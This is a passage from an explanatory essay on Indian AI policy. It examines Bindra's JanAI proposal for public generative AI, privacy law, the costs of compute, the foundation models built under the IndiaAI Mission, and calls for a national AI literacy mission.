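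In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford disputes the common view that regulation has stifled technology in Europe. She attributes Europe's lag behind the United States mainly to a fragmented market, a shortage of investment capital, bankruptcy laws that punish failure and difficulty attracting talent from abroad. The timing supports her on AI, because the AI Act's heaviest duties do not yet apply to anyone. Companies may hold back in anticipation of a law, but that can hardly explain a gap that opened long before it. Even so, a badly drafted rule such as the advisory of 1 March can do damage.

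Several Indian critics think their government has worried too much about innovation. SCC Online argues that MeitY, in its effort to promote AI, failed to address dangers that need regulation. After the ministry released non-binding guidelines in November 2025, MLex's *AI regulation in India needs teeth, enforcement of clear laws, experts say* reported that experts were calling for clearer, enforceable rules on deepfakes, copyright and the displacement of workers. Bindra agrees about deepfakes, but he would rather retrain workers than protect their current jobs, and he expects the companies and the courts to settle copyright questions.

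In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) takes the position furthest from Bindra's. He wants India to pass a binding law that borrows the EU's risk tiers, learns from Europe's mistakes and holds the state to the same standard as business. The inclusion of the state matters most for the comparison with Bindra, because a list of known evils is likely to consist of things that criminals and companies do. A government is unlikely to list its own use of AI to decide who receives a benefit or whom the police should watch. MeitY may also be heading towards a general law, since Nadkarni reports that its top civil servant said in July 2026 that it would begin drafting AI regulation.

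## Why does he want India to build public AI as well as write rules?

Bindra wants India to offer generative AI to everyone as a public service, partly so that the country can build its own safeguards into the technology. He calls the idea JanAI, a pun on "GenAI" and *janata*, a Hindi word for the people. He made the argument about safeguards in 2023 and has said much less about it since. The government has paid for many Indian models, but the developers own them, so India has not really tried what he proposed.

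### What is JanAI?

Bindra set out the plan in September 2023 with Sudhir Tiwari, an executive at the software consultancy Thoughtworks India. Bindra and Tiwari (2023), in *What should India's AI model look like?*, started from India Stack, the country's shared public digital systems. These include Aadhaar, which gives residents a digital identity, and UPI, which moves money between bank accounts. Anyone can use them, and companies build their own services on top. Bindra and Tiwari wanted to add AI as another layer:

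1. The government, the IT industry and technical institutes such as the IITs would jointly build a language model called BharatLLM, using the data that India Stack generates.
2. They would tune it for Indian languages and problems.
3. India would offer it to the whole population as a public service.
4. Companies would make specialised versions, and startups would connect their products to it, alongside ChatGPT and other models.

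They called this a "third path". In the United States, they wrote, big technology companies lead AI development, while in China companies work with the government and build its safeguards into their models. Like the Chinese approach, JanAI would depend on a partnership between government and industry. The main difference is that anyone could build on JanAI.

Bindra repeated the plan almost word for word in December 2023, this time as his own proposition, in an interview with Reputation Today, a public-relations magazine. By March 2025 he had changed it. In *India must build its own LLMs and apps*, he added Indian chips, data centres and basic research, and argued that China's DeepSeek had shown how to build a good model with fewer and older chips. He still wanted AI to be free and part of India Stack, but no longer mentioned privacy safeguards or training on India Stack's data.

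In the May 2026 podcast, Bindra described JanAI mostly as a way of reaching people. He guessed that more than 80% of Indians do not know generative AI exists, and told Ranjan that JanAI could reach them through apps and the devices they already own.

Other people use the name JanAI too. Padaki and Roychoudhury, who work for the Head Held High Foundation, wrote the Deccan Herald article *JanAI for All*. They want AI for the masses that is accessible, affordable, indigenous and safe. Their plan for 100 "AI-powered livelihood districts" is not Bindra's.

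### Would public ownership make AI safer?

Bindra and Tiwari wrote that JanAI would give India the chance to build safeguards on privacy and bias. They did not explain how, but the best argument is that an owner has more control than a regulator. A government that owns a model can choose its training data, test whether it treats one caste or language group worse than another, and correct the model if it does. A regulator has to get the same information from a company, which may be abroad, and then force the company to act.

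The problem with public AI is that the state would be regulating itself. This happened with Aadhaar, whose authority was both custodian and regulator of its database, as Open's *The Three Sins of Aadhaar* pointed out in 2017. A ministry that has promoted a national model has a reason to play down the model's faults. Section 17 of India's data protection law also lets the government exempt any of its agencies, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI, Surveillance and Privacy in India*, so the body running JanAI might not have to follow the privacy rules.

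Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, warned against measuring digital sovereignty by how freely the government can impose its wishes on its own people. JanAI would need a regulator independent of the ministry and able to punish it. Bindra is not known to have proposed one.

MeitY already has a milder version of this conflict, because it both leads on AI policy and funds Indian models. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government was set to take a small stake in the company in connection with subsidised computing. But ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the developers the government supports keep the intellectual property, so the models are not publicly owned. The government could still make its money and chips conditional on tests for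 privacy and bias, which would achieve some of what Bindra wanted without a state-owned model.

### Could India train a model on its citizens' data?

India Stack's data is less useful for training a language model than the 2023 plan implies. A UPI record shows who paid whom, when and how much. That could help a bank predict which borrowers will default, but it would teach a model almost nothing about writing Tamil. The model needs enormous quantities of text for that. Krishnan Narayanan, a technology researcher writing in Shaastra, noted that DeepSeek needed more than a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to train its base model.

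Payment records are also personal. India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* requires an organisation to get a person's consent before processing such data, unless the purpose is on a list of "legitimate uses". Consent must be specific, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In one of the Act's examples, a woman agrees to let a telemedicine app access her phone contacts, but her consent does not cover them because the app does not need them. By the same reasoning, consent to process a payment does not allow anyone to train a chatbot on the payment record.

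DeepStrat's *India's Privacy Bill (DPDP, 2023)* contrasted companies, which must keep to the agreed purpose, with the state, which can often use personal data without consent. For example, the state may reuse data from certain official databases to provide someone with a benefit or service. JanAI fits this exception poorly, because it covers serving the person whose data the state uses, whereas startups would build all kinds of products on the model. Parliament could probably solve the legal problem by making JanAI a statutory function, because the Act also allows data processing for such functions. These rules do not start until May 2027, but a model that India builds now would still be in use then.

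*Privacy in the Age of AI*, by iSPIRT, a volunteer group that helped develop India Stack, recommends two technical methods that could reduce the risk to privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's records have much effect on the model. A confidential clean room uses secure hardware to let a program process data that its operators cannot see. Both make leaks less likely, but neither ensures that people have agreed to the new use of their data.

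### Is privacy collective in India?

Bindra and Tiwari wanted the safeguards to follow "Indian notions of collective and societal privacy", which they said sometimes differ from the West's focus on the individual. They did not define the phrase, which could mean that individuals should give up some privacy for the good of everyone, or that groups need protection as well as individuals.

The first meaning conflicts with the Supreme Court's August 2017 ruling in a case that began as a challenge to Aadhaar. All nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right. Marda (2017), in *9-0 to privacy!*, wrote that people had often portrayed privacy as a Western idea imported by India's elite. The judges rejected the claim that privacy is an elite concern and said that everyone is entitled to it, whatever their class or income. *Aadhaar and the judgment*, a column in Business Standard, described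 the ruling as a reminder that India was founded to put the individual before the collective.

But in 2018 the same court held that the government could restrict individual privacy for the collective good of delivering welfare without corruption, according to Singh in *Aadhaar and data privacy*. Bindra could cite this ruling in support of JanAI, though the comparison is not very close. Aadhaar has to identify people to check that a ration or a payment goes to the right person, while a language model has no similar need to identify its users.

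The second meaning would require more protection than the law now gives. I-CONnect's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* explains that algorithms can draw conclusions about whole populations even without data that identifies anyone. A lender could learn from anonymous payments that people in one district often default, and then refuse loans to everyone there. A public model with rules against this would protect people better than consent forms do, so the second meaning is the more attractive reading of Bindra's proposal.

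His later remarks make it less certain that he meant this. In 2026 he told Ranjan that Indians' low concern about ethics had, "perversely", helped to make digital public infrastructure and direct welfare payments successful, and that it would be very difficult to do the same in other countries. He had studied the cultural side of Indian attitudes to privacy at Cambridge, so the remark was not careless, and "perversely" suggests that he was not praising the indifference. The remark is still hard to reconcile with his call for safeguards. If India Stack grew quickly because few people objected to it, a government trying to repeat that success has little political reason to add protections that would slow it down.

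Indians may also be more worried than he thinks. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* describes a survey by the research firm Forrester, with about 1,500 respondents in India's big cities and 3,000 in Australia and Singapore:

| | Urban India | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as a serious threat to society | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Are willing to share personal data to improve AI | 46% | 13% | 18% |

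Bindra seems to be right about privacy, but wrong if he means that Indians are relaxed about AI in general. The survey did not cover villages and small towns, where most of JanAI's intended users live.

### Is a language model like a payment system?

Bindra's comparison of public AI with UPI is weakest on cost. A payment is a short message between banks, so processing one more costs almost nothing, and a good payment standard can last for decades. A language model uses expensive chips every time it answers a question, and its developers have to replace it often to keep up with competitors.

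MeitY's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of Rs 104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years, while Google is spending $15 billion on a single AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The mission has lined up 38,231 GPU chips, roughly one for every 37,000 Indians. Suppliers bid an average of nearly Rs 115 per chip per hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). At that price, running all of them for a year would cost about Rs 38.5 billion, more than a third of the five-year budget. The mission therefore could not come close to affording a free chatbot for the whole country at present.

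Smaller models cost much less, and in September 2025 Vaishnaw, the technology minister, said the government would prefer them for fields such as health, farming and law, Business Standard reported. If a model is small enough to run on a phone, the state also avoids most of the cost of answering users' questions. Narayanan suggested that India build its own models for critical areas such as national security and healthcare and rely on foreign ones for less sensitive work.

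Another option is to provide what developers need to build models, such as data, instead of a model itself. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argued against spending over 40% of the mission's money on computing, since the price of computing is falling anyway. He thought India's real advantage lay in its languages. StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI* reports that the EkStep Foundation, which earlier built a public education platform and gave it to the government, is working on public data platforms that any company or department can use. Such platforms are closer to how India Stack works than a national chatbot would be, because a good collection of Marathi speech stays useful when the models change.

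Private companies have also made access cheaper. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google offered Reliance Jio's 505 million subscribers its Gemini Pro plan for 18 months, Mint reported. These offers weaken the case for a public chatbot in the short run, but the companies can end them or change the terms.

### What has India built?

India has built many parts of JanAI, but not yet the universal public service. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, 12 large and eight small. The models already launched included two language models from the startup Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay.

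Two more models followed in November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). EKA-1 is an open model that covers English and all 22 of India's officially listed languages. Dhīr comes in two small versions. It can run on a phone without an internet connection and keep the user's data there, which protects privacy better than sending every question to a government server.

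Chariot-1 followed three weeks later, and includes a language model and a system that speaks English and ten Indian languages. Its developers created a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts, so the model can use what it learns in one language to help with another. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the method can represent Indian text with as few as two-fifths of the tokens that OpenAI's system needs. Fewer tokens mean less computing, which addresses one reason AI costs more to use in Indian languages than in English.

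Use of the chips has been less impressive. The mission rents them to startups, researchers and public bodies for about Rs 65 an hour, which the government says is nearly a third of the global average. By August it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. All its chips together could supply that in about ten days, although the model developers may have separate allocations. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government now plans to add 10,000 more GPUs and buy five years of time on them in advance, while encouraging the suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad.

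Bhashini, a government translation and speech service, is the closest thing to JanAI that the public can already use. It supports more than 36 languages but had only about 1.2 million downloads by February 2026, fewer than one for every thousand Indians. The download count understates its reach, because more than 450 customers also use its technology. The mission's competitions have produced another 20 AI tools that public institutions now use. Aadhaar and UPI also took years to spread, but so far nothing suggests that public AI is growing as fast as they did.

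### A national mission for AI literacy

Bindra thinks India needs more people who know how to use AI. He told Ranjan that money spent on tools, startups and Nvidia chips is "not going to land unless people are AI literate". AI Spectrum India reported that by November 2025, at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, he was using "third way" to mean mass AI literacy, with lessons in regional languages and short courses certified by industry.

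Bindra sells such training, and his evidence for its importance is weak. He cited a study by MIT's NANDA project as finding that 95% of generative AI startups fail to scale, partly because people were not literate enough to use their products. The study was about AI projects inside companies, and it attributed their failures in large part to tools that did not learn from feedback or fit the way people worked. India's idle chips are also weak evidence. Developers and researchers are the ones who rent GPUs, so low demand suggests a shortage of AI projects more than a lack of AI skills among the public. His argument is stronger for ordinary users, who cannot benefit from a free service they have never heard of.

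The government already runs several programmes of the kind he wants. One offers schoolchildren in Classes 6 to 12 three 15-hour modules on AI, and the 2026 budget proposed AI labs in 15,000 schools. Bindra praised the teaching of AI in schools but told Ranjan that India still does not treat AI as a "national mission" on the scale of the Green Revolution in farming or digital public infrastructure. In March 2025 he had welcomed MeitY's creation of a national mission for AI, so he seems to want wider political commitment more than another programme with that name. He did not suggest a budget, a target or a minister to lead such a mission.

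He also named population control as a mission that had worked. During the Emergency of 1975–77, that campaign sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion, so it is a poor model for a programme that would depend on citizens' trust and perhaps their data. AI literacy may make that trust harder to win, since people in the Forrester survey who knew more about AI were also more concerned that it was biased. If Bindra's courses succeed, Indians may question JanAI more closely than they did Aadhaar.
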